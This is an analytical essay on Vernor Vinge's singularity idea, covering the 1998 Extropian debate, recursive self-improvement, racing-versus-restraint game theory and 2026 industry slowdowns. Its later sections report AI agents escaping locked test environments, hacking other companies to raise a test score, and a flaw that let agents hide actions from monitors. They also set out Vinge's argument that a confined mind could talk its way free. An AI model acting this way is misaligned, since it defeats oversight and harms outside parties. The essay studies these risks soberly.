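Vinge explained why so much would follow from a superhuman mind by comparing its appearance to that of human thought. Natural selection can test a design only by building it. A species of bird evolves a longer beak for catching fish only if chicks that hatch with longer beaks leave more young than the rest over many generations. As Vinge put it, "the world acts as its own simulator". A person who wants a better fishing spear can picture a longer one, realise that it would be too heavy and picture a lighter one before cutting any wood. Vinge thought that running what-ifs in our heads lets us solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. A machine that ran them much faster than we do could be as far beyond us as we are beyond the lower animals. It could also work on designing a still more intelligent machine, which would need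 even less time to design the next.

The comparison works best for problems that someone can solve by thinking. A simulation can replace a trial only if it is accurate. The spear maker can test a design mentally because they already know how wood behaves, but nobody knows enough about the human body to test a new drug that way, and a five-year trial takes five years however fast the scientists think. Max More, a founder of the Extropians, argued in 1998 that a very fast mind would still have to wait for the results of its experiments.

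Vinge expected the change to be faster than any earlier technical revolution. He thought developments that people had believed were a million years away might happen in the next century. The event that set it off might surprise even the researchers responsible, who would protest that they had only been "tweaking some parameters". He admitted he had only analogies for what would happen a day or a month later.

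Vinge named some signs that the singularity was approaching. Automation would take over higher and higher level jobs until there was true technological unemployment, and radical ideas would become commonplace more and more quickly. When he began writing, it seemed easy to think of ideas that would take decades to spread. By 1993 the delay seemed more like eighteen months, although he wondered whether he was just losing his imagination with age.

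### Three separate claims

Vinge's essay runs together three claims:

- Superhuman minds will exist within a few decades.
- Once they exist, progress will run away.
- People cannot foresee what the result will be.

In a 1998 comment on Vinge's essay, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called these three claims superintelligence, verticality and unpredictability. He asked whether there would still be a singularity if only some of them came true. The question matters because none of the claims implies the next.

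Superhuman machines would not necessarily lead to runaway progress, because improving them might get harder as they get better. Suppose the first one takes a year to design a better one. If each successor takes half as long as the one before, any number of generations will fit into two years. If each takes twice as long, fifteen years will produce only four new generations. Vinge gave no way to tell whether greater intelligence would shorten the work more than greater difficulty would lengthen it.

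Runaway progress can still be predictable. People who can't stop a forest fire can predict that it will burn until it runs out of trees. Bostrom thought a superintelligence would have its builders' values unless they made a serious mistake, and that we could predict a good deal of its behavior from those values. Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist, pointed out that physics already rules some things out, such as signals that travel faster than light. The future can also be unpredictable without runaway progress, as it was in 1800, when nobody could have described the world of 1950.

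In his replies to the commentators, Vinge reduced the singularity to two points. Superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and the progress it brought would be "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He called verticality only a plausible side effect. He said he meant a place where a smooth, simple model fails and people need a more complicated one, and had never meant that anything would become infinite. This version is much easier to defend than the one in the essay, because even someone who expects the change to take a century could accept it.

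### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge distinguished weak superhumanity, a human-like mind that runs faster, from strong superhumanity, a mind of a higher kind. A mind that ran a million times faster than a brain would live through about 2,700 years in a day. But it would still have only a person's abilities, and Vinge guessed that it would burn out within a few weeks of outside time. In 1998 he wrote that the most conservative form of uploading people and speeding them up would give only weak superhumanity.

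Vinge found it hard to say what strong superhumanity would be like, so he asked his readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed. He doubted that a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. The dog would have more time but no new abilities. Cleverly rewiring its mind before speeding it up might give a different result. Vinge thought most speculation about superintelligence dealt with minds that are merely fast, and that thinking about strong superhumanity would lead to better guesses about the world after the singularity.

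Human minds may gain more from speed than dogs' minds would. Dogs can't write or teach each other mathematics, whereas people have gone from stone tools to computers in perhaps 50,000 years without much change in their brains. A community of human-like minds running a million times faster could do that much thinking in under three weeks, though it couldn't do the experiments. It might also work out how to build a higher kind of mind. If so, Vinge's two kinds of superhumanity could arrive close together, and it would matter less which came first.

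Vinge expected strongly superhuman minds to have selves unlike ours. They would exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows, copy and merge pieces of themselves, and grow or shrink to suit the problem. He thought our ideas of good and evil would not fit such a world, because they assume separate, unchanging minds that can exchange only a little information. This is a better reason to doubt our predictions than the comparison with dogs, because much of what we can predict about people depends on each person having one body and one set of interests.

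### The Extropians' debate of 1998

Hanson thought that conversations about the singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine the idea properly. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he explained that he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version of it, and 13 did. Vinge replied, and then anyone could join a discussion on the Extropians' email list from 6 to 20 September 1998. *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013) reprinted eight of the comments.

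Most people Vinge had talked to doubted that anyone could build a machine as intelligent as a person. The commentators mostly accepted that it was possible, and he was surprised that they objected instead to his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

#### Could people understand posthumans?

Hal Finney, a programmer, took up the popular analogy that posthumans would be to us as we are to insects. In a post reproduced in Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), he argued that insects predict people rather well. A butterfly has a simple built-in model of the world in which large animals are possible threats, and since some people do chase butterflies, the model works. Lice, fleas and roaches have prospered alongside humans without understanding anything about human society. Finney concluded that we might likewise predict some simple things about posthumans while most of their thoughts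 remained beyond us.

This is correct but incomplete, because butterflies fail to predict some of the things that matter most to them. A butterfly can flee from a child with a net, but it can't foresee that a farmer is about to plough up its meadow. If we could predict posthumans only as well as insects predict us, we might still fail to foresee the actions that would kill us.

Hanson rejected Vinge's claim that we would understand posthumans no better than a goldfish understands us. He argued that a goldfish can't understand us because it can't think abstractly about anything, but that once a creature has language and general concepts, someone can explain a more capable mind to it, at least in outline. He added that groups of people already understand things that no single person does. He also complained that the word "unknowable" had become a mental block and that many of Vinge's fans rebuked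 anyone who tried to think past it, and he asked Vinge to rebuke those fans.

Vinge said he had no "killer argument" against this. He still suspected that superhumans would be unknowable, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. Perhaps only a small part of a superhuman would be self-aware, as with us, and that part might be no deeper than a person. It would make decisions by extraordinarily good intuition, which would come from a vast number of processes it wasn't conscious of. Vinge also agreed that people should speculate about superhumans, and said that doing so would be "a matter of life and death" if the change came slowly.

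Vinge doesn't seem to have moved further towards Hanson. In a 2008 interview that Orban published as *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he said he believed more strongly than most people that nobody could see past the singularity, and he brought up the goldfish again. Hanson's point about language is good, but it may not support Vinge's critics as much as they want, because a patient can understand in general what a surgeon is doing without having any idea what she will do next.

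Other participants thought that the singularity had already happened or never would. Damien Sullivan argued that companies and markets were already superhuman minds. He had heard that no single person could fully understand a Boeing 747, yet a company could build one. If the singularity means creating something that can make things too complex for any individual to understand, then language, money, writing and law brought it about some time ago. Vinge had heard a version of this argument at an AI conference in 1982, when someone in the audience told him that the singularity had happened centuries ago.

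Michael Lorrey thought of the singularity as a horizon that moves away as people approach it. He expected people to see further ahead as they became more intelligent, and always to think of themselves as human. He thought some people already found internet culture as incomprehensible as a superhuman one. Damien Broderick, an Australian writer who had published a book about the singularity, objected that these people called its members geeks and nerds rather than regarding them with awe.

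Vinge agreed that someone who became superhuman would experience the change as a horizon. But he thought this image assumed that the same person would be there throughout, and he compared the change to a four-cell embryo becoming a child. The child is so different from the embryo that it seems odd to say the embryo has moved closer to its horizon, even though we could describe the change as merely enhancing the embryo.

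#### Would progress run away?

Hanson thought the real dispute was about timing. In a post of 7 September, Hanson wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that, over a billion years, our descendants could create superhuman minds and a world that we can't imagine. Vinge expected this to take a few years once such minds existed. Hanson could find only one argument for it, the comparison with evolution, which he took to mean that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors involved. He raised two objections:

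- Progress became much faster over the last hundred thousand years, up to about a century ago, although human brains didn't get any faster.
- Computers became enormously faster over the last century, but overall progress hardly sped up.

Finney replied that computers might not have been powerful enough yet to make much difference. He suggested that if their total power kept growing, to thousands and then millions of times that of all human brains, and their methods for solving problems were as good as people's, humanity's ability to solve problems might grow as much. Hanson answered that even then progress would double only about every two years, and he wasn't sure that was fast enough for Vinge.

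Doubling every two years would be very fast by any ordinary standard. It means growing by 41 percent a year and becoming about a thousand times larger in twenty years. If the world economy did this, people might reasonably call it a singularity even if the growth rate never rose again.

In his commentary Hanson had made a more basic objection. If everyone became smarter overnight, production would jump once, because many tasks would become cheaper, but it would not necessarily keep growing faster afterwards. Students learn how to learn, but they don't become infinitely productive, because teachers start with the most useful ideas. For decades computers had made chip engineers much more capable, but chips had kept improving at the same steady rate because each design was harder than the last.

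Hanson thought Eliezer Yudkowsky had come closest to a coherent argument for an explosion. Yudkowsky had described computers that reach human level and take over the research on faster computers. They take two years to double their speed. Working twice as fast, they complete the next doubling in one year and the one after that in six months. The sum of 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on is 4, so their speed becomes infinite after four years.

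Hanson asked whose computing power the speed of research was supposed to depend on. If it depended on all of humanity's, the tripling of the world's population since 1930 should have visibly changed how fast computers improved, and it hadn't. If it depended only on that of the people designing hardware, doubling their number next year should halve the time computers take to double in speed, which he didn't think anyone expected.

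Yudkowsky answered that the story was an illustration of positive feedback rather than a technical argument, and that it "does not describe a plausible situation". The story left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and improvements in the quality of thought, all of which he expected to speed things up. He argued that once technology can improve intelligence, the speed of progress depends on how far it has already gone, and that positive feedback tends to drive things to extremes. He said that with a computer as powerful as the brain and a Manhattan Project, he could produce a machine with superhuman scientific abilities within five years, and that the singularity would follow between an hour and a year later.

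Yudkowsky was right that feedback changes the situation, but it doesn't always lead to an explosion. Sullivan pointed out that engineers were already using each generation of chips to design the next, a feedback loop that had produced steady exponential growth. He accepted that computers would do more of the work in future but saw no reason for growth to become explosive.

Hanson had hoped to keep the discussion focused by examining one person's views, but this didn't work. Yudkowsky objected to the approach in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* (Yudkowsky, 1998), writing that Vinge had noticed the singularity rather than invented it, so there was no need to ask him what it was like. He later wrote a parody of the King James Bible in which each participant sees the singularity in terms of his own profession. The mathematician sees something self-referential and unknowable, the economist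 sees a rapid but knowable revolution, and Yudkowsky sees intelligence, because he loves it.

When Vinge joined in on 16 September, he repeated his two points and separated a "hard takeoff", in which the change is sudden, from a "soft takeoff", in which it is gradual. He also gave his odds, while calling it foolish to bet:

1. A very hard takeoff that grows out of computing spread over many small devices.
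2. No singularity, because people never learn to manage complex software.
3. Intelligence amplification, equal in likelihood with a gentle takeoff in which humanity and its machines become one huge organism.

Hanson gave up and wrote that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans", and that Vinge wasn't willing to elaborate on or defend his dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast this would happen. This is a little harsh, since Vinge had given reasons, but they were the same analogies he used in 1993, and he never offered a testable model.

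### If the singularity never happened

Vinge was more specific about what would count against his forecast. In 1993 he considered that Penrose or Searle might be right about machine minds, or that single neurons might compute far more than most people believed. If so, he expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s because people would be unable to automate the design of increasingly complicated chips. They would have very powerful computers that they couldn't improve, and no machine would ever wake up. This would seem like a golden age but would also be the end of progress, as the biologist Gunther Stent had predicted in 1969.

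Searle's view doesn't really imply this prediction, because a program could lay out a chip without being conscious. Part of the prediction nearly came true anyway around 2005, when the clock speeds of ordinary processors stopped rising much. But the main obstacle was heat rather than the difficulty of design, and manufacturers responded by putting several processors on each chip.

By 1998 Vinge thought software was the most likely obstacle to the singularity. He proposed "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Each tenfold improvement in hardware would add the same fixed amount to what software can do. Vinge expected people to give this explanation in 2050 if the singularity hadn't happened by then, but he didn't claim it was true, and he admitted he had no way to measure how effective software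 is.

Vinge also suggested how to tell in advance whether to expect the singularity. If programmers kept building large systems by conventional, predictable engineering, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If they turned to unpredictable methods that resemble biology, the singularity was probably coming, and in ten or fifteen years people might describe the most powerful systems as if they were animals. This was a good guess, since neural networks, which nobody designs in detail, began to win image-recognition contests decisively in 2012 and now dominate AI.

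Vinge returned to the subject in two later talks. *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (Vinge, 2005) describes an equilibrium in which hardware and software stop outrunning each other and programmers imagine that they will finally have time to do things right. *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007), a talk at the Long Now Foundation, describes an "Age of Failed Dreams" in which elderly nerds in 2040 are still asking where the singularity is. In this scenario, software projects that try to use the growing power of hardware fail more and more spectacularly. For example, one mistake in a fully automatic air traffic system might bring a dozen planes to the same point at once. Customers stop asking for more powerful chips because nobody can use them, and manufacturers slow down although physics would let them continue.

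He then sketched three futures for humanity after that. In the first, countries return to threatening each other with nuclear annihilation and may carry it out. In the second, a golden age, a smaller population becomes rich and wise and has thousands of years to catch up on important insights that people missed while technology was advancing too fast for them. In the third, which he found much more plausible than the golden age, civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers. He recommended self-sufficient settlements in space as a way to survive such disasters. He wrote that the singularity was still the likeliest outcome that wasn't a catastrophe. According to the Long Now Foundation (2007), Vinge answered "About four hours" when someone asked during the questions how long machines would be smart enough to exterminate us without being wise enough to keep us around.

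Hardware has done almost the opposite of what Vinge described in his scenario of failed dreams. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the supply of chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. This growth partly reflects how much companies are willing to spend, but they would hardly spend so much on chips nobody could use.

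### Was Vinge right about the dates?

According to a summary that Paton reposted, the novelist Bruce Sterling in 2004 called the singularity an "end-of-history notion" that was "showing its age", and observed that it was almost 2005 and the world was still intelligible. His objection was premature, because Vinge's forecast window only began in 2005.

Vinge predicted in his abstract that people would have the "technological means" to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, that is, by March 2023. If he only meant enough hardware, he may have been right, because by Moravec's estimate computers had roughly caught up with the brain by then. Superhuman intelligence itself had not arrived. In his 2007 talk, Vinge defined the singularity as the creation of beings who surpass people "in every intellectual and creative dimension". As of October 2026, AI programs surpass people in some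 of those dimensions but not all. Vinge said he would be surprised if the singularity came after 2030.

Vinge also counted close cooperation between people and machines as a route to superhumanity. He wrote in 1993 that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test. By that loose standard the singularity had nearly happened already, so it seems fairer to judge his forecast by the stricter definition.

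### Is progress running away?

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude programs, reports that it is handing over a growing share of AI development to AI systems and is working faster as a result. Anthropic thinks that, taken far enough, this could lead to a system that designs its own successor without help. It says that "we are not there yet" and that the outcome isn't inevitable, but that it could come sooner than most institutions are ready for. Anthropic has a commercial interest in making its programs sound powerful, but less reason to admit what they can't yet do.

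Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement, and they disagree about its definition as much as the Extropians did about the singularity's. Two economists who wrote about it for METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, complained that conflicting definitions had caused much confusion. In their main analysis, they and seven colleagues avoided the term and asked the narrower question of whether AI systems could make progress accelerate by themselves if nobody added more researchers or chips.

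Cunningham and colleagues answer this by following what happens when AI algorithms become 1 percent more efficient, which means that a given ability takes less computing to achieve. The improvement affects further research in two ways:

- It changes how hard the next improvement is to find. Usually the easy ones go first.
- It makes AI systems more capable, and they then help more with the research.

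If the two effects together make algorithms improve more than 1 percent faster, the percentage growth rate keeps rising on its own. At exactly 1 percent, growth stays exponential. Below that, growth gradually fades unless people keep adding researchers and chips.

This makes Hanson's objection precise, and he was right about ordinary technology. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the first effect is well below 1 percent, and steady progress has needed more and more research. Good, whom Vinge followed, thought there would "unquestionably" be an explosion once machines could design better machines. Cunningham and colleagues show that an explosion doesn't necessarily follow even if machines can do all the research, because the difficulty of finding improvements may grow faster than the machines' ability to find them.

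They also tried to estimate where AI stands now, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. For progress to sustain its own acceleration, each additional point would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. From the speed-ups that AI engineers report, they estimated that the actual figure has been about 9 percent since coding agents appeared, or three fifths of what is needed. At that level, a 10 percent improvement from outside leads to another 6 percent, then 3.6 percent, and so on, adding up to 25 percent. AI is therefore multiplying the effect of people's work, but the gains would die out without that work.

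The estimate is rough, as its authors say, and engineers may misjudge how much faster they work. They also found evidence that the return has been increasing lately, so it could reach the threshold soon. But better algorithms have depended in the past on ever larger computers, and a shortage of electricity or money could slow their growth. Phil Trammell, another of the nine, argued in a July 2026 report, cited in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), that even fully automated research might not bring a singularity quickly, because only some of the work can be done in parallel. Even a thousand times as many machines wouldn't help with experiments that have to wait for each other's results.

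Two papers from October 2026 set stricter tests for recursive self-improvement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) distinguishes AI that assists with research from a reliable process in which AI systems repeatedly do most of the work of improving their successors, with little human direction. It treats the second as uncertain because AI systems still struggle with long, complicated tasks. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) counts a process as recursive self-improvement if each system in turn helps produce a successor that can make the next comparable improvement with less work. According to the paper, progress can also accelerate while improvements get harder, as long as enough extra researchers work in parallel and share their results. Faster AI progress each year is therefore not enough to show that AI is improving itself.

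If progress did start to accelerate by itself, the acceleration might not last. Suppose training an AI takes two steps that each cost $50 million, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step a hundred times cheaper lowers the total from $100 million to $50.5 million, and further improvements to it can save at most another $500,000. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind because AI is likely to help most where it is easy to check whether an idea works.

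They also point out that machines might rapidly get better at improving algorithms without getting much better at anything else. Vinge assumed that a mind able to design its successors would be superhuman in general, but a program could be brilliant at optimising other programs and still be unable to run a company or make a scientific discovery that needs years of fieldwork. Progress would then accelerate rapidly in AI laboratories, but most people might notice little difference. A brief period of rapid improvement in broader abilities could matter more, because it might be enough to produce a superhuman mind, which is all that Vinge's 1998 definition requires for the singularity to begin.

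## Could superhuman machines be prevented, confined or steered?

In his 1993 essay, Vinge asked whether people could avoid the singularity and, if not, whether they could survive it. He thought people could neither prevent it nor keep the machines confined. He had some hope that people could influence how the singularity began, though he couldn't say what they should do.

### The inevitability argument

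Vinge wrote that if the singularity can happen, it will, even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". He had two premises:

- Every advance in automation gives an advantage to whoever has it. The advantage may be economic, military or even artistic.
- If one party gives up the advance, a rival will take it.

He concluded that a law or custom against such machines "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

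Moravec came to much the same conclusion for slightly different reasons. In his synopsis of *Robot*, he called intelligent machines "a near-term inevitability", barring cataclysms. He expected each step towards them to benefit the people who invent, make and use robots. He listed competitive advantage among the benefits, but his argument doesn't depend on it, because people in a country with no rivals would still want better cleaning robots. Vinge expected people to continue even though they were afraid, because somebody else would get there first. A treaty that everyone kept would therefore remove Vinge's reason for expecting them to continue, but not Moravec's, since people would still want the robots.

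Vinge's first premise is less convincing for the last step, building the superhuman machine itself. He insisted that such a machine would not be humanity's tool. If he was right, it's hard to see what advantage a government would gain by building one, and a government that believed him would have little reason to want to be first. His argument works only if governments are unsure which advance is the dangerous one, or think they could control a machine their rivals couldn't, but both conditions seem realistic.

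### When would restraint hold?

Suppose two countries, A and B, can each race to build a superhuman machine or hold back. The table gives invented payoffs for A, and B's are the mirror image. In the middle column, whoever builds the machine can control it. In the right-hand column, if either country races, there is a 20 percent chance of a disaster in which each loses 10 points, which is an average loss of 2 points each.

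| What the countries do | A's payoff if the machine is controllable | A's payoff with a 20 percent risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| A races, B holds back | 4 | 2 |
| A holds back, B races | 0 | −2 |
| Both race | 1 | −1 |

In the middle column, A does better by racing, whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. B is in the same position, so both race and get 1, although each would get 3 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the situation Vinge described.

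The risk of disaster changes this. If B holds back, A now prefers to hold back as well, because 3 is better than 2. Mutual restraint is stable, since neither country gains by breaking it alone. But mutual racing is also stable, because if B races, A faces the disaster either way and may as well try to win. With these numbers, A should hold back only if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. So Vinge was right that fear isn't enough to stop a race, since two terrified governments could both race because each expects the other to. But they could also both hold back, and his argument doesn't rule that out.

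The payoffs in the right-hand column hold only if a second racer adds no danger. If each country's machine has its own independent 20 percent chance of causing the disaster, the chance rises to 36 percent when both race, and A's payoff drops to −2.6. A would then do better to hold back even if B raced. The excuse that somebody will build it anyway is therefore much weaker when every extra builder adds to the risk.

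Verification gives each country grounds to trust the other if there is a risk of disaster, and makes cheating less profitable even if there isn't. Suppose A agrees to hold back but cheats, and inspectors have a probability d of catching it early enough for B to start racing too. Cheating then earns A an average of 4 − 3d, which is less than the 3 it would get by complying if d is more than a third. The inspectors don't need to be perfect, but they need to be quick and to cover everyone who could build the machine. If ten parties are each independently 90 percent likely to comply, the chance that all ten comply is only 35 percent.

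*Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for AI developers, describes several ways to organise a pause, from voluntary action under public pressure to a legal requirement. In one version, a single auditor tests the models of several developers, and they all pause if any model fails. This gives each developer some evidence about what the others are doing, which a purely voluntary pause doesn't provide.

### Bill Joy and relinquishment

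Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, thought people might decide not to build such machines. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), published in *Wired* in April 2000, he dated his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he ran into the inventor Ray Kurzweil at a conference. He warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building things on the scale of molecules) could make humans an endangered species. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences later printed his brief October 1999 talk on the subject as *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (Joy, 2000). As Dixon explained in *Manifest Technology*, Joy wanted a broad public discussion of the risks and raised the possibility of voluntarily giving up research in these fields, which he called relinquishment.

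Joy thought the atomic scientists' experience showed how a project can develop a life of its own, and why scientists should take personal responsibility for what they make. Nuclear weapons are also the obvious precedent for restraint, since treaties have limited them for decades. But a bomb needs uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can track. Joy feared that his three technologies would mostly need knowledge, which would make it harder to check whether anyone had given them up. AI may be easier to check than he feared, at least for now, because training the most capable systems takes huge data centres full of specialised chips.

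The Extropians' reply, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), called Joy's thoughts about relinquishment unrealistic and accused him of not having read earlier work on future technologies. The novelist Robert J. Sawyer called Joy's essay an "antitechnology manifesto" in a Canadian newspaper piece, which he reprinted as *Bill Joy, 15 years on* (Sawyer, 2015), although one of his readers pointed out that Sawyer had agreed with Joy about the dangers of AI. Kurzweil accepted only limited relinquishment, such as a promise not to build machines that can copy themselves in the wild.

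I think Kurzweil's reply

 is the most useful of these, because a narrow ban costs much less than a broad one. Joy's version would have meant giving up whole fields, including the medicines that genetic engineering has since produced, and sick people would have had good reason to object. Recent proposals are narrower. The Center for AI Safety reported on an open letter of 2025 in which more than 50,000 people called for a halt to superintelligence in particular. In 2026 two members of the US Congress, Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders, proposed a bill to outlaw it permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control," Casar wrote. This leaves most of AI alone, but somebody has to decide where the limit lies, and preferably before a company has trained a system that exceeds it.

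### Slowing down in 2026

In 2026 many of the people building the most capable AI systems began to say that progress was too fast. On 21 July OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies to score higher on a test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that this had shaken even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

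A week later, 1,224 employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet had the tools to slow everyone down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that they were not asking for a pause. In effect, they accepted Vinge's premises but treated his conclusion as a problem that somebody might solve.

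Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. He also quoted signatories who wanted quite different things. Leo Gao of OpenAI thought that people had to coordinate a slowdown to survive, while one of his colleagues opposed stopping and wanted only to reduce unlikely but terrible risks. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could kill everyone, thought the letter played down the danger. He wrote that the authorities would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed about whether its chance of collapsing was small or very large.

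Some companies did slow down voluntarily. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. In September it stopped training its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to get limited internet access. That pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

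On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off training its next model from November to January, although no incident had forced it to. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reported that more than 100 employees were moving to safety work. Amodei said the delay had already helped the company find and fix over 18,000 security problems in its own systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

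These pauses count partly against Vinge, because companies gave up time that their rivals could have used. But the pauses lasted only weeks, and nobody abandoned the goal. A Bulgarian news report, *Страх от загуба на контрол*, noted that Anthropic had released two new frontier models earlier in November, and that both companies said they aimed to moderate the pace rather than stop.

#### Amodei's case for slowing but not stopping

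Amodei had set out his reasons in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and that a more capable group of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's could have done catastrophic damage. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when people first called for one, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. But he thought an extra year or two with current models could greatly reduce the risk.

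He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with the same access as employees, much as some banks have government supervisors on the premises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on limits, and finally governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian countries. The evaluators do the same job as the inspectors in the payoff example, because without them no company can tell whether the others are keeping their promises.

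The evaluators have started work, though perhaps not quite as Amodei promised. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reported that six METR researchers had had access to new Claude models since mid-October, with privileges similar to employees'. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that companies were giving evaluators less than full employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets. Restricting access limits the problems evaluators can find.

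Amodei also wanted to slow AI that improves AI by making companies wait after training a new frontier model before using it to improve the next one. He recommended 60 to 90 days for a future law, while Anthropic adopted 14 days for itself. Even the 14-day wait would limit the runaway that Vinge feared, because a company could get through at most 26 generations a year however fast the machines worked. The longer wait would allow only four to six. The wait makes less difference at present, because building a generation takes much longer than 14 days. It also doesn't limit how much better each generation can be.

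But Amodei (2026) still rejected a full stop, calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. The first repeats Vinge's argument. Zvi replied that this argument applies only if one side pauses alone, and wanted Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. If he wouldn't, his other two reasons have to justify continuing, and Zvi thought Amodei had not explained his claim that AI could be safe.

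A company that is ahead can slow down for a while without losing its lead. If it is six months ahead and works at half speed while its rival continues at full speed, the rival will catch up after a year. To slow down for longer without losing its lead, the company needs the rival's agreement.

#### What governments did

Governments have more power than companies to make others slow down, and the US government has already used some of that power. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic suspended two of its models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its models because of officials' concerns. This contradicts the idea that nobody can hold back a useful machine, although the restrictions affected who could use the models and didn't stop the companies from developing better ones.

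President Trump refused to go further. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reported that he responded to Amodei's September essay by saying "whoever wins AI wins". In China, the state-run *Global Times* called the essay an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. It had some reason to be suspicious. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in *The Indian Express*, explained that Amodei wanted to keep advanced chips out of China while asking it to cooperate. Both reactions fit Vinge's argument well. In the payoff example, Trump was describing the middle column, where the winner gets a machine it can control, and Amodei was describing the right-hand column.

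Relations improved a little afterwards, and the two countries agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. IFP, an American think tank, recommended that they also use their talks to prepare ways of verifying a future agreement. The AI Futures Project suggested in *How to pace the US frontier* that it may be good to start with regulation inside the United States. A federal law may be more likely once the Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Trump could veto it.

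So far, Vinge has been more right about governments than about companies. But almost everyone in this debate was talking about delay, and a delay of a few months or years doesn't test his argument that people can't prevent superhuman machines. The main benefit of delay would be more time to make the machines safe.

### Could people confine a superhuman machine?

By Vinge's account, the engineer Eric Drexler agreed in *Engines of Creation* (1986), his book on nanotechnology, that superhuman machines would arrive soon and threaten humanity's position. But Drexler thought people could confine them with rules or physical barriers, then examine their output and use it safely. Vinge called this Good's ultraintelligent machine "with a dose of caution".

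Vinge thought confinement was "intrinsically impractical". He asked his readers to imagine being locked in their own house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do and with whom they have only limited contact. Over some years of their own time, he argued, they could surely come up with helpful advice that would also happen to set them free.

The prisoner has only weak superhumanity, but it thinks a million times faster than its masters. For every hour that passes outside, it has about 114 years to think. If the masters take five minutes to read a message and discuss it, the prisoner has almost ten years to prepare for their answer.

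But a prisoner who knows very little about the masters might spend a century thinking about their last message without learning much more from it. The prisoner might also burn out first, as Vinge expected of a sped-up human mind. The masters can also limit their questions to those whose answers a simple program can check, such as requests for mathematical proofs, so that they don't need to trust the prisoner's advice. But they then lose most of what they wanted a superhuman mind for. A new drug or an economic plan is useful because it changes things outside the prison, and people who can't fully understand it can't be sure what else it will change.

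The masters also choose how fast the prisoner thinks. If they ran the machine at human speed, the 114 years would shrink to an hour, but the machine would be far less useful to them, and a rival who ran one faster would get ahead. Vinge's objection to confinement therefore depends partly on his objection to prevention. If rivals could agree to hold back, they could also agree to run their machines slowly and check the results carefully.

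#### Confinement in practice

The machines that escaped confinement in the incidents of 2026 were not superhuman in general. During its September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents test its strengthened defences, and the agents found unknown flaws that let them leave their restricted environments and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws before it resumed training. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research separately found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had since repaired everything that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified the repairs.

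This supports Vinge's conclusion more than his argument. He imagined a machine clever enough to outwit the people confining it, while these agents exploited ordinary mistakes in computer security. People can correct such mistakes, and OpenAI said it had found no easy way for the agents to reach the internet while staying hidden from its monitors. Confinement is still useful if people can see it fail, because they can then switch the machine off and learn from what happened. It would be much less useful if people could no longer correct anything after the machine's first escape.

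### Would safe machines lose to dangerous ones?

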